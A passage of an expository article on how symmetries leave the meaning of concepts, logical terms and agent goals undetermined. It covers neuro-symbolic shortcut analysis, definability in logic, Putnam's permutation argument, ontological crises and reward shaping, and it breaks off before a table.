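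Under componentwise symmetry, any colour can become any other as long as both objects change in the same way, and the same goes for shapes and materials. This gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 symmetries, which can turn any of the twelve solutions into any other, so the unexplained share is 0%. Typed symmetry gives the same group and the same result.

The most direct way to force global symmetry onto this task is *padding*, which gives every attribute three values, numbered 0, 1 and 2 in the order a configuration file lists them. Colours and materials never use the number 2. One-to-one mappings remain impossible because there are six positions and only three labels, so Xu had to drop the one-to-one requirement to get any result.

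A permutation of the three numbers must now work for all attributes at once. It must leave 2 in place, or it would turn a real colour into one that does not exist. The only nontrivial symmetry left swaps 0 and 1 in every attribute, which exchanges red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star, and leaves the toroid unchanged. The twelve solutions fall into six orbits of two, so symmetry explains only 6 of the 66 pairs. The other 60, or 90.91%, count as unexplained.

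Nothing in the rule sets the toroid apart from the other shapes. It stays fixed only because it comes last in the file. When Xu reversed the list, the cube became the fixed shape, and with another order it was the star. The set of shapes that the analysis treated as interchangeable changed with the order of the list, but the figure stayed at 90.91%, which makes the error harder to notice.

Another translation avoids the error by tagging each value with its type, so that "colour 0" and "shape 0" are different labels. The permutations that preserve the solutions then act exactly like typed symmetries.

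The two sound definitions can also disagree. The rule does not mention size, and when Xu included the sizes of the two objects, the number of solutions rose to 108. Componentwise symmetry still explained every pair because it can change the two sizes independently. Typed symmetry left 44.86% of pairs unexplained because it changes both sizes in the same way and cannot make equal sizes different. The definitions' agreement that 0% of pairs are unexplained therefore holds for the six positions that the rule mentions.

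Xu also generated 5,433 random constraint sets whose attributes had different numbers of values. The only symmetry was doing nothing in 97% of them with padding, and in about 62% under the componentwise definition. In this sample, the absence of any other componentwise symmetry proves that a set has more than one solution, so its reading is not unique. Every set had an attribute with three or more values. If a set had only one solution, that solution would leave at least two of those values unused, and exchanging them would be a componentwise symmetry.

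### An exact answer for yes-or-no concepts

When all concepts are yes-or-no, Xu proves exactly when symmetries account for every alternative. A componentwise symmetry then flips a chosen set of positions, and we can write it as a string of binary digits with a 1 at each flipped position. Flipping adds this string to the solution digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. We write this addition as ⊕, so 01 ⊕ 11 = 10.

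If two strings are symmetries, so is their sum, because one can carry out the two flips one after the other. A set of strings that contains 00…0 and is closed under ⊕ is a *linear subspace*. An *affine coset* is what results from adding a fixed string *s* to every member of a subspace *L*:

*s* ⊕ *L* = {*s* ⊕ *a* : *a* in *L*}.

By Xu's theorem, symmetries connect all solutions exactly when the solution set is an affine coset or, equivalently, when there are equal numbers of solutions and symmetries.

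Flipping at least one position always changes a string, so only the identity symmetry leaves a solution unchanged. Each orbit therefore has as many members as there are symmetries. If all solutions lie in one orbit, they are the strings *s* ⊕ *a* for a single solution *s* and all symmetries *a*, and these strings form an affine coset. Conversely, if the solutions form a coset *s* ⊕ *L*, every member of *L* is a symmetry, and these symmetries can take any solution to any other, so all solutions lie in one orbit.

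In the "exactly one of the two" version of the stop rule, the symmetries are 00 and 11, and the solution set is 01 ⊕ {00, 11} = {01, 10}, an affine coset. The "pedestrian or red light" version has three solutions, which cannot form a coset because a coset is the same size as its subspace, and that size is always a power of two. The only symmetry is 00, so each solution is its own orbit and all three pairs of solutions are unexplained.

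Affine cosets are the solution sets of parity conditions, which specify whether the number of "yes" values among certain concepts is odd or even. "Exactly one of two" is a parity condition because one is the only odd number between zero and two. Traffic rules rarely depend on parity, so symmetry should explain little about them.

Because all orbits have the same size, the unexplained share follows from two numbers, the number of symmetries |Aut| and the number of solutions |Φ|:

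unexplained share = 1 − (|Aut| − 1) / (|Φ| − 1).

In the driving benchmarks, 812,250 combinations of the twenty concepts lead to the answer "stop, and do not turn". There are only two symmetries, so the share of alternative readings that no symmetry explains is 1 − 1/812,249, or about 99.9999%. The other seven answers that the rule can produce also have two symmetries each, and their shares are at least 99.66%. As Xu points out, the shares are this close to 100% only because there are so many solutions, and the informative finding is that there are only two symmetries.

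The only symmetry that changes anything flips a concept called "follow". The rule allows driving forward if there is a green light, if the car is following traffic or if the road is clear. But whenever the car has no reason to stop, the road is already clear, so "follow" never affects the answer, which makes it a *dead* concept. A network can output the wrong value for a dead concept in every scene without changing its decisions. A reader could easily miss this because "follow" appears in the rule.

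Many of the 812,250 combinations are contradictory, such as a traffic light that is red and green at once. When Xu repeated the analysis without them, the solution sets shrank by factors of 2.6 to 6.7, but between 96.97% and 99.9993% of pairs remained unexplained. For the four answers that allow driving forward, the green light became a second dead concept. The symmetries of a specification therefore depend on which situations can occur as well as on its rules.

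### When symmetry explains everything and when it fails

For concepts with more than two values, no exact criterion is known, but Xu proves several sufficient conditions. One covers rules in which the positions fall into independent blocks and one free value in each block determines the rest. CLE4EVR's rule has this form, because the colour of one object determines the colour of the other. So does a rule that two digits must have a given sum. If the sum is 3, the first digit can be anything from 0 to 3 and determines the second. Any solution can then be turned into any other by permuting these four values for the first digit and permuting the second digit's values to match.

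This result concerns one sum at a time. No relabelling that changes any digit preserves all sums at once, even if each image has its own permutation. It would have to raise every first digit by a fixed amount and lower every second digit by the same amount, which is impossible within the range 0 to 9. The full addition task therefore has no value symmetry, but it can still have a shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues explain that a network can report the two digits in reverse order, since 3 + 1 equals 1 + 3. Processing the two images separately prevents this.

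A rule made of alternatives joined by "or" also passes if relabellings map one alternative onto each of the others and symmetries connect all solutions within that alternative. In CLEVR-Hans3, another collection of picture rules, one class requires a large cube and a large cylinder but does not specify which object is which. Swapping the names "cube" and "cylinder" exchanges the two cases, and symmetry explains every pair. In another class, one description requires metal while the other allows any material. Renaming cannot turn a fixed value into a free one, and symmetry leaves 75.29% of pairs unexplained.

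Symmetry can fail to explain everything for several reasons. A simple one is that some value occurs in more solutions than another value at the same position. A symmetry rearranges the solutions without adding or removing any, so it can only exchange values that occur equally often. An *absorbing element*, a value that settles the result regardless of the other inputs, typically creates such an imbalance. Zero does this in multiplication. There are 19 pairs of digits whose product is 0:

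- the pair (0, 0);
- nine pairs with 0 first and another digit second;
- nine pairs with another digit first and 0 second.

The first digit is 0 in ten of these digit pairs, and each other digit comes first in only one. Every symmetry must therefore leave 0 in place at both positions, so the three groups in the list are separate orbits. This leaves 57.89% of the pairs of solutions unexplained. For the other 31 products with more than one solution, symmetry explains every pair of solutions. The stop rule fails for the same reason, since a "yes" from one detector determines the answer regardless of the other detector's output.

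Rules without any "or" or absorbing element can fail too. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* each take one of three values, and the only constraints are *a* ≠ *b* and *a* ≠ *c*. Every symmetry must rename the values of *a* and *b* in the same way, because otherwise it would make them equal in some solution. The same holds for *a* and *c*, so *b* and *c* also share a renaming. A shared renaming cannot turn equal values into different ones, so no symmetry maps any of the six solutions with *b* = *c* to any of the six with *b* ≠ *c*.

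Sometimes counting is enough to show that symmetries don't explain every alternative reading, because an orbit can never have more members than there are symmetries. A 4 × 4 Sudoku has 288 solutions, but its constraints force every cell to use the same renaming of the four digits, and there are only 24 such renamings.

The Kandinsky task required a separate proof. In the version that Xu analyses, two of three objects must agree in shape and colour, and the third must have a different shape. If objects 1 and 2 match, object 3 can be any colour, but if object 3 is one of the matching objects, it must have the same colour as the other. Renaming colours and shapes cannot turn one case into the other, so the three possible choices of matching objects remain separate, and 81.99% of pairs are unexplained. Allowing the objects to trade places lowers this to 44.72%, and no relabelling of values or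 objects explains the remaining pairs.

| Rule | Solutions | Unexplained pairs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects match in colour, shape and material | 12 | 0% | independent blocks |
| Two digits have a given sum (17 sums) | 2 to 10 | 0% | one digit determines the other |
| Two digits have the product 0 | 19 | 57.89% | absorbing element |
| Kandinsky pattern | 162 | 81.99% | alternatives that no renaming exchanges |
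| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 288 | 91.99% | more solutions than symmetries |
| Driving: stop, do not turn | 812,250 | 99.9999% | not an affine coset |

Across eleven families of rules, the share of alternative readings that no symmetry explains ranged from 0% to 99.9999%. In the analysis scripts, Xu recorded fifteen predictions for eight of the families, and thirteen were correct. Both errors were about CLEVR-Hans3 classes, where Xu expected "or" to keep symmetry from explaining the alternative readings, but it did not. The conditions drawn from this comparison are more reliable than assuming that "and" is safe and "or" is not, but they do not cover every rule.

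### What an audit for symmetries misses

Stop rules for vehicles and machines often list hazards, any one of which is enough reason to stop. Such rules are *monotone*, meaning that changing a report from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "stop" to "go". Xu proves that the only flip symmetries of a monotone rule are those that flip only dead concepts. To see why, suppose that flipping some group of detectors never changes the answer. Then, for any fixed setting of the other detectors, setting the whole group to "no" gives the same answer as setting it to "yes". Every other combination lies between these two extremes and so gives the same answer, which means that no detector in the group affects the answer.

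A rule with ten hazards, each sufficient for a stop, therefore has only the trivial symmetry, which changes nothing, even though 1,023 combinations of reports lead to a stop. An auditor who looked for value symmetries in this rule would find no others, and would be badly wrong to conclude that the answers determine the concepts.

Searching for symmetries also doesn't reliably save computing time. For rules written as compact logical circuits, Xu shows that deciding whether a particular yes-or-no concept is dead, meaning that flipping it never makes a difference, is coNP-complete. That is as hard as Takemura and colleagues' question of whether a reading is unique. The proof attaches a new concept *x* to an arbitrary formula and considers the rule "*x* and the formula". In this rule, *x* is dead exactly when the formula can never be true, and no one knows a fast general method for deciding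 that.

Deciding whether a circuit has any nontrivial symmetry is also coNP-hard, although the proof needs a randomized reduction because the original formula may have accidental symmetries. The problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a relabelling that works for all inputs?". Xu proves that, for yes-or-no concepts, the problem is not among the hardest in that class unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. For monotone circuits, the problem is coNP-complete because it reduces to looking for dead concepts.

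To check whether a reading is unique, an auditor should therefore search directly for a second one. Takemura and colleagues' algorithm does this, and so does countrss, a tool that Bortolotti and colleagues released with their benchmarks to count shortcuts before any training. The number of combinations can limit direct counting. According to Takemura and colleagues, the method countrss uses generates every possible combination of true concepts, and the full Kandinsky task has about 387 million. But one alternative is enough to show that the specification is ambiguous, whatever the cause.

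Symmetries are still useful for sorting the alternatives after a search has found them. If all readings lie in one orbit, they differ only by a renaming, and an auditor can describe the whole ambiguity by listing a few permutations. Such an ambiguity can still cause harm. CLE4EVR's rule has no unexplained pairs, yet eleven of its twelve solutions are wrong for any given picture, and a goal such as "collect the red cubes" depends on which one the network outputs. An unexplained alternative may also not occur in practice. Xu, who also trained networks on some of these rules, describes a symmetry analysis as "a map of candidate failure sites rather than a forecast".

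Formal verification does not rule out alternative readings either. Marconato and colleagues consider a designer who uses a verification tool to check that a car always stops for pedestrians. The tool can prove that the car stops whenever the concept "pedestrian" is true. If the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the proof remains valid, but it no longer establishes whether the car stops for actual pedestrians.

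## Symmetries of a logical theory and the meaning of its terms

Since about 1900, logicians have studied how far a set of statements can determine the meaning of its own terms. Like the research on constraint sets, their work uses exchanges that leave the statements true, but the structures are often infinite and the exchanges can involve terms as well as objects.

### Objects that no formula singles out

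In logic, a *structure* is a collection of objects with some named relations or operations, such as the complex numbers with addition and multiplication. Every complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are real and *i* is a square root of −1. *Complex conjugation* turns *a* + *bi* into *a* − *bi*. It preserves sums and products, so it is an automorphism, and it exchanges *i* and −*i*.

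A *formula* is a statement built from the named relations, equality, "not", "and", "or", "for every object" and "there is an object". It has no *parameters* if it mentions no particular object by name. A formula *defines* an object if it is true of that object and of nothing else. No formula without parameters can define an object that an automorphism σ moves:

1. By definition, σ preserves the named relations, so a basic statement is true of *a* exactly when it is true of σ(*a*).
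2. Adding "not", "and" or "or" cannot destroy this agreement.
3. If "there is an object that stands in this relation to *a*" is true because of *b*, then the same statement about σ(*a*) is true because of σ(*b*). The converse holds because σ can be undone. "For every object" reduces to "there is no object for which not".
4. Every formula that is true of *a* is therefore also true of σ(*a*). If these are two different objects, no formula is true of *a* alone.

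So no formula defines *i*, and *Quantum identity, content, and context* (2021) calls *i* and −*i* indiscernible for this reason. Letting formulas name *i* as a parameter removes the ambiguity, because −*i* can then be defined as the number that gives 0 when added to *i*. The parameter works like a pin in a set of constraints.

Whether an object can be defined depends on the structure that contains it. In the real numbers, √2 is the only number that is a square and whose own square is 2, since negative numbers have no real square root. In the complex numbers, every number is a square, so being a square does not distinguish √2 from −√2. *Complex numbers* (2026) constructs an automorphism of the complex numbers that sends √2 to −√2.

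The same text proves that the real numbers have no automorphism except the identity. An automorphism sends squares to squares, so it preserves the order of the real numbers. It also leaves every fraction in place, and since there is a fraction between any two real numbers, it must leave every real number in place. Yet most real numbers have no definition, because one can list all formulas but not all real numbers. In a finite structure, by contrast, an object that no automorphism moves always has a definition. Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, likewise found that some natural conjectures about symmetry and indiscernibility are false.

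### Padoa's method

A *theory* is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them, and a *model* of the theory is a structure in which the axioms are true. In 1900, Alessandro Padoa presented a method for showing that a theory does not define one of its terms, *P*, using the others. The method is to find two models that have the same objects and agree on every term except *P*. If a definition of *P* followed from the theory, the other terms would determine *P*, and the two models could not differ.

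A permutation σ of the objects can supply the second model. Suppose σ preserves every term other than *P*, and let *P*′ be true of σ(*a*) exactly when *P* is true of *a*. Replacing *P* with *P*′ gives a structure isomorphic to the original, so it satisfies the same axioms. If *P*′ differs from *P*, the theory does not define *P* in terms of the others.

*Tarski on Padoa's method* (Hodges 2007) presents an example that Adolf Lindenbaum gave in 1926, which shows that knowing which distances on a line are equal does not determine which points lie between which others. Lindenbaum's argument covers the whole line, but a shorter one works for the numbers *p* + *q*√2, where *p* and *q* are fractions. Let σ send *p* + *q*√2 to *p* − *q*√2. Then σ(*a*) − σ(*b*) = σ(*a* − *b*). The distances |*a* − *b*| and |*c* − *d*| are equal exactly when *a* − *b* is either *c* − *d* or *d* − *c*, so σ preserves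 equality of distances. But σ does not preserve betweenness, because 1 lies between 0 and √2, and σ leaves 0 and 1 in place while sending √2 to −√2.

Padoa also claimed that two such models exist whenever a term has no definition. Hodges shows that this is false in *second-order* logic, which also allows statements about all sets of objects. The second-order axioms of arithmetic fix the structure of the natural numbers. Take a set *X* of numbers that no formula defines, and add a term *R*, with an axiom that *R* applies to *n* for each number *n* in *X* and an axiom that *R* does not apply to *n* for every other number *n*. These axioms determine *R*, so no two models can differ only in *R*, but *R* still has no definition.

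Evert Beth proved Padoa's claim for *first-order* logic, whose quantifiers range only over objects. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) restates Beth's theorem in terms of isomorphisms, which are one-to-one correspondences between structures that preserve the named relations. A theory defines *P* through its other terms exactly when every isomorphism between two of its models with respect to those other terms also preserves *P*.

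The two models may differ from the one the author of the axioms had in mind. For example, no formula in addition and multiplication defines π, but the real numbers have no symmetry that could show this. The first-order sentences true of the real numbers are also true of larger number systems that contain infinitely small numbers. If ε is one of these, π and π + ε satisfy exactly the same formulas. The two models that Padoa's method requires are then the larger system with the name "π" referring to π, and the same system with the name referring to π + ε.

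### Points and lines

An exchange can also affect the terms of a theory. The best-known case comes from projective geometry, which grew out of the study of perspective drawing. It adds "points at infinity", where parallel lines meet. The projective plane has three axioms:

- Any two different points lie on exactly one common line.
- Any two different lines have exactly one common point.
- There are four points of which no three lie on one line.

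Exchanging "point" with "line" and "lies on" with "goes through" swaps the first two axioms. The third becomes the statement that there are four lines, no three of which go through one point, and this follows from the axioms. The exchange therefore turns every theorem into a theorem. Geometers call this the *principle of duality*.

*Hilbert, Duality, and the Geometrical Roots of Model Theory* (Eder and Schiemer, 2018) describes Moritz Pasch's proof, from 1882, that exchanging "point" and "plane" in a theorem of three-dimensional geometry also gives a theorem. Each of Pasch's axioms has a counterpart among the axioms, so replacing every term in a proof with its partner gives a correct proof of the partner theorem. For plane geometry, Schiemer (2021) writes the exchange as a translation of formulas that swaps "point" and "line" and reverses the direction of the relation between them.

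An individual plane need not have this symmetry. The Hall plane of order 9 has 91 points and 91 lines. According to the online list *Projective Planes of Small Order*, its automorphisms divide the points into orbits of 10 and 81, and the lines into orbits of 1 and 90. An exchange of points and lines that preserved the relation between them would turn each orbit of points into an orbit of lines of the same size, so no such exchange exists. This plane has one line that is different from all the others, but no such point. Its dual, which uses the lines of the original plane as points, does have such a point. Hall, Swift and Killgrove (1959), in *On Projective Planes Of Order Nine*, therefore count a plane of this kind and its dual as two planes.

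Suppose one geometer uses "point" for what another calls a line, and "line" for what the other calls a point. As long as they discuss only what follows from the axioms, they will never disagree. If both examine the Hall plane, they will disagree about whether it is a point or a line that is unlike all the others.

### Readings of a theory in its own terms

The exchange of points and lines is an example of a *self-interpretation*, a translation of a theory's vocabulary into its own formulas that turns theorems into theorems. In the definition from *Rigid Theories* (Engler and Zayton, 2026), the translation replaces each basic relation with a formula, and another formula specifies which objects belong to the new domain. These may also be pairs or longer lists of old objects. The words "not" and "and" stay as they are, while "for every" and "there is" range over the new domain.

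A self-interpretation builds a second model inside every model of the theory. For example, one can reinterpret Successor Arithmetic, the theory of zero and the step to the next number, by reading "zero" as 5 and restricting the domain to the numbers from 5 onwards. The formula "*y* comes five steps after *x*" then matches each old number with a new one. This formula is a *definable isomorphism*, which means that it pairs old and new objects in every model and preserves all the relations. Engler and Zayton regard such a self-interpretation as trivial, and they call a theory *rigid* if all its self-interpretations are trivial.

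Successor Arithmetic also has a reading that is not trivial. Its objects are pairs of numbers that begin with 0, 1 or 2. The pairs (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on serve as the ordinary numbers. The remaining pairs form a chain with no beginning or end:

… → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (0, 0) → (0, 1) → …

The axioms are still true, because every object except the new zero is the successor of another, no two objects have the same successor, and no chain returns to its start. But counting up from the new zero never reaches the second chain, so the new numbers do not have the structure of the old ones. If the new objects must be single numbers, Successor Arithmetic has only trivial readings.

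The theory of the projective plane is not rigid either, since a definable isomorphism would match the points of the Hall plane with its lines. The main results in *Rigid Theories* concern arithmetic, algebra and set theory:

| Theory | Subject | Rigid? |
|---|---|---|
| Presburger Arithmetic | addition of natural numbers | yes |
| True Arithmetic | every true first-order sentence about adding and multiplying natural numbers | yes |
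| Peano Arithmetic | the usual axioms for addition and multiplication | no |
| Real closed fields | every first-order sentence true of the real numbers | yes |
| Algebraically closed fields | number systems in which, as in the complex numbers, polynomials always have roots | yes |
| ZF and ZFC | the usual axioms for sets, without and with the axiom of choice | no |

The result for Presburger Arithmetic is older and comes from Pakhomov and Zapryagaev (2020).

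In Peano Arithmetic, the argument uses a sentence *O* that the axioms leave undecided. One self-interpretation makes *O* true and another makes it false. Adding *O* to the axioms and repeating the step with a new sentence gives infinitely many readings. The argument works for every consistent extension of Peano Arithmetic in the same vocabulary whose axioms a computer program could list. It does not apply to True Arithmetic, which is also an extension in that vocabulary, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no program can list its axioms. True Arithmetic is rigid because any model of it definable inside the natural numbers is a copy of them, and a formula can match each number *n* with the object *n* steps after the model's zero.

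These other readings of Peano Arithmetic are not symmetries. Engler and Zayton also consider just the self-interpretations that another self-interpretation can undo, up to a definable isomorphism. Peano Arithmetic and ZF are both rigid in this narrower sense. A symmetry can always be undone, so neither theory has a symmetry that changes its meaning, but both have infinitely many other readings. Like the rule for stopping at pedestrians or red lights, they are ambiguous for a reason that a search for symmetries would miss.

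### Why no extension of ZFC is rigid

Adding true sentences to Peano Arithmetic eventually produces a rigid theory. For ZFC, no consistent choice of additional axioms does so, unless the new axioms also bring new vocabulary. The proof builds a second universe of sets inside the first. In a simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. The objects of the new universe are functions that assign a set to every natural number *n*.
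2. An *ultrafilter* determines which sets of natural numbers count as large. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large. Anything that contains a large set is large, as is the overlap of two large sets. The proof uses an ultrafilter in which no single number forms a large set.
3. Two functions count as the same object if they agree for a large set of *n*. The function *g* is a member of *h* if *g*(*n*) is a member of *h*(*n*) for a large set of *n*.
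4. By a theorem of Jerzy Łoś, a sentence is true in the new universe exactly when it is true in the old one.

The new reading therefore preserves all theorems. But the new universe has an additional "natural number", the function *g*(*n*) = *n*. It counts as a natural number there because all its values are natural numbers. It differs from every ordinary number *k* because *g*(*n*) equals *k* for only one *n*, and a set with only one member is not large.

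Suppose a formula defined an isomorphism between the two universes. The isomorphism would have to match 0 with the new 0. If it failed to match some number with its ordinary copy, there would be a smallest such number. But the isomorphism would match the previous number correctly and preserve the step to the next one, so it would match this number correctly too. It would therefore match all the ordinary numbers with their copies, leaving nothing to match with *g*. But an isomorphism has to reach every object.

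The simplified proof needs a particular ultrafilter. ZFC guarantees that suitable ultrafilters exist, but in general no formula defines one. Engler and Zayton follow a suggestion by Ali Enayat and use a construction by Kanovei and Shelah that combines all ultrafilters in a definable order. Whether ZF has a consistent rigid extension in its own language remains open, and any such extension would contradict the axiom of choice.

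The readings in the proof for Peano Arithmetic assign different truth values to some sentences, so a list of accepted sentences could rule out some of these readings. The second reading of ZFC, however, gives every sentence in the language of set theory the same truth value as the original does, so someone who can only ask which sentences are true cannot tell the two apart.

### Rigid theories and rigid models

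A rigid theory can have models with many symmetries. For example, the theory of algebraically closed fields is rigid, but conjugation is a symmetry of the complex numbers. Conjugation swaps *i* and −*i* but leaves addition and multiplication unchanged, so as a translation of the vocabulary it is the identity. A theory can therefore determine the meaning of "plus" and "times", up to a definable isomorphism, without determining which of the two square roots of −1 is *i*.

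A model can also have no automorphism except the identity even though its theory is not rigid. If ZF has a model made of actual sets that includes all members of its members, there is a smallest such model. A set is determined by its members, so an automorphism of this model that moved a set would also have to move one of its members, then a member of that member, and so on without end. No such endless chain exists, so the only automorphism is the identity. The sentences true in this model form an extension of ZFC, so its theory is not rigid.

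### Putnam's permutation argument

Even a rigid theory determines its terms only up to isomorphism. The mathematician David Hilbert saw nothing wrong with this. In a letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, which Eder and Schiemer quote, Hilbert wrote that the "points" of geometry could just as well be love, law and a chimney sweep, as long as one matches the old things with the new ones and transfers the axioms accordingly.

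Around 1980, in "Models and Reality" and *Reason, Truth and History*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same technique to argue that the truth of sentences cannot determine what words refer to. He started with the usual interpretation of a language and changed it using a permutation π of the objects in the world. A name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), a predicate that applied to *a* now applies to π(*a*), and relations change in the same way. Suppose π exchanges a sleeping cat called Tibbles with the Eiffel Tower. "Tibbles" now refers to the tower, and "is asleep" applies to every object to which π maps a sleeping thing, including the tower. "Tibbles is asleep" remains true, and every other sentence also keeps its truth value.

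Putnam extended the argument to possible situations. The sentence "A cat is on a mat" can stay true in exactly the same situations even if "cat" actually refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. The new meanings depend on the situation:

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meaning.
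- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and the sentence is false because no cherry is on a quark.

An automorphism permutes objects while leaving every relation unchanged. Only some permutations do this, and for the real numbers only the identity does. Putnam instead allows any permutation and then adjusts the relations to fit it. For example, one can swap 0 and 1 among the real numbers and redefine addition so that adding 1 leaves every number unchanged.

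Symmetry reduces the number of such reinterpretations. Two permutations produce the same interpretation exactly when they differ by an automorphism, so a structure with *n* objects has *n*! / |Aut| interpretations of the same form. Three places on a circle with the relation "next" have six permutations and three automorphisms, the rotations, which leaves two interpretations, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. Three objects in a row with the relation "before" have no symmetry except the identity, so all six permutations give different interpretations.

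Rigidity does not answer Putnam's question either. A self-interpretation has to be expressible in the theory's own vocabulary, but there may be no formula that describes Putnam's permutation. If there is one, it is a definable isomorphism, and Engler and Zayton count the new reading as trivial, whereas Putnam asks which of these isomorphic readings is about actual cats.

People who share a database can face the same ambiguity. Zaccarini and Masolo (2025), in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, point out that users who agree about the truth of every sentence may connect those sentences with very different states of affairs. This does no harm in one case they describe, where a person says "Zeus is in bad mood" whenever it is about to rain. A listener who believes the world is a computer simulation can still learn to expect rain, although the two disagree about what exists.

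### "Just more theory"

Most replies to Putnam look for something besides true sentences to connect words to objects. On a causal account, "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, caused people to use the word as they do. Putnam objected that this account is just more theory, because it only adds sentences to the theory being interpreted. The permutation that makes "cat" refer to cherries also reinterprets "causes" and "refers", so the sentence "'cat' refers to the things that cause its use" remains true.

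David Lewis proposed a different constraint in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984). Some properties are more *natural* than others, because the things that have them really are alike. Being a cat is fairly natural, while being a cat in some situations and a cherry in others is not. On this view, the correct interpretation makes most of what people say true and assigns reasonably natural properties to their words. Putnam's rejoinder applies here too, since the permutation can reinterpret the word "natural".

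Lewis replied that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires the interpretation itself to assign natural properties to words, rather than requiring the sentence "words refer to natural properties" to come out true under some interpretation. Defenders of causal accounts can similarly reply that cats must actually have caused the use of the word "cat", however "caused" is reinterpreted. Putnam did not accept that the world could select an interpretation in this way, and held that only the users of a language can interpret it.

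The permutation theorem supports Lewis on the narrower point. It shows that the truth of sentences does not determine reference, but it leaves open whether something else could. It cannot settle whether the world contains natural properties or causal relations of the right kind.

The distinction also matters for specifications, though this is an inference from the philosophical debate. The pin φ(*n*₁) = 1 identified the correct label in the four-digit example because *n*₁ stood for the network's response to actual images of a 1. A rule stating "the label 1 means one" would only add another sentence to interpret, and a network that had swapped 1 and 2 could satisfy it if the rule's terms were interpreted with the same swap.

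### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

An agent that replaces its model of the world may have to reinterpret its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls such a model an *ontology* and gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, a goal that refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal would then have no obvious meaning.

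De Blanc proposes a procedure for simple ontologies with finitely many states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's goal *U* assigns a value to every state of the old ontology *O*₀. The procedure looks for a translation φ from the new ontology *O*₁ to *O*₀ and a translation back, written φ⁻¹. Both may be uncertain, so φ can map one new state to several old states with different probabilities. The new goal is *U* ∘ φ, which translates the new state into old terms and uses the old value.

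The procedure evaluates translations by comparing predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, the outcome should agree with a direct prediction in the new ontology, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. The observations should also agree, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁. The same requirements apply in the opposite direction. The procedure adds up the discrepancies, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and searches for the translations with the smallest total.

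De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It first believes the corridor has four places, then discovers there are five. The best of ten searches matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and divided the new middle place almost equally between the two old middle places. The translated goal gave the value 1 to the right end and 0 to every other place, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large ontologies.

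The corridor has no symmetry, since the agent's actions and observations distinguish left from right. De Blanc does not discuss ontologies with a symmetry, but the effect is easy to work out. Let σ be an exchange of states in *O*₁ that preserves all transitions and observations. Replacing φ with φ ∘ σ, and adjusting the reverse translation to match, only rearranges the entries in the comparisons. The total discrepancy therefore stays the same, so if φ is a best translation, φ ∘ σ is too.

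This does not affect the goal whenever *U* ∘ φ ∘ σ = *U* ∘ φ. For example, suppose the right end of the corridor consists of two places that look and behave alike, and the agent reaches one or the other by chance. A best translation sends both to the old right end, so exchanging them does not change the goal.

In other cases the procedure cannot determine the goal. For example, an agent might have two rooms, A and B, that look the same, and the actions "stay" and "switch rooms". It wants to be in room A. Its new ontology also has two identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2. Matching A with either 1 or 2, and B with the other, gives perfect predictions. Both matchings satisfy de Blanc's requirement that a translation between two ontologies of the same form should be an isomorphism. A uniform mixture of the two predicts worse than either, so the search ends with one of them, and its random starting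 point determines which room the agent will want.

If the agent translates its belief about its present location in the same way as its goal, it behaves identically under both matches. An agent that believes it is in room A stays there, whatever number the room receives. But if the new ontology comes with separate information that the agent is now in room 1, the agent stays when the search matched A with 1 and leaves when it matched A with 2.

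## Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

The goal of the agent with two identical rooms depended on the rooms' names in its new ontology. A goal can also remain undetermined even when everyone agrees on the states and the transitions between them, because many reward functions lead to the same choices.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key difficulty. The most extreme member of the set is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of 0 and is optimal, so the zero reward fits any expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This heuristic excludes the zero reward, but the expert's actual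 goal may not be the reward that separates them most sharply.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress, because a learner that earns something only at the end of a long task gets little guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer is *potential shaping*. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

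*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

A *terminal* state, in which the agent stays forever and earns nothing, must have potential 0.

To see why this is safe, suppose the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The additions change its return by

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) in the next bracket, and the same happens at every later step. After *n* steps, only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. Since γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded over the finite set of states, γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Shaping therefore changes every return from *s*₀ by −Φ(*s*₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so this change is the same for all its policies and their ranking stays the same.

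Consider a corridor that leads from A through B to C, where C is terminal. The only reward is 1 for entering C, and γ is 0.9. In B the agent can also wait or go back to A. The table shows the rewards for two choices of potential, with Φ(C) = 0 in both:

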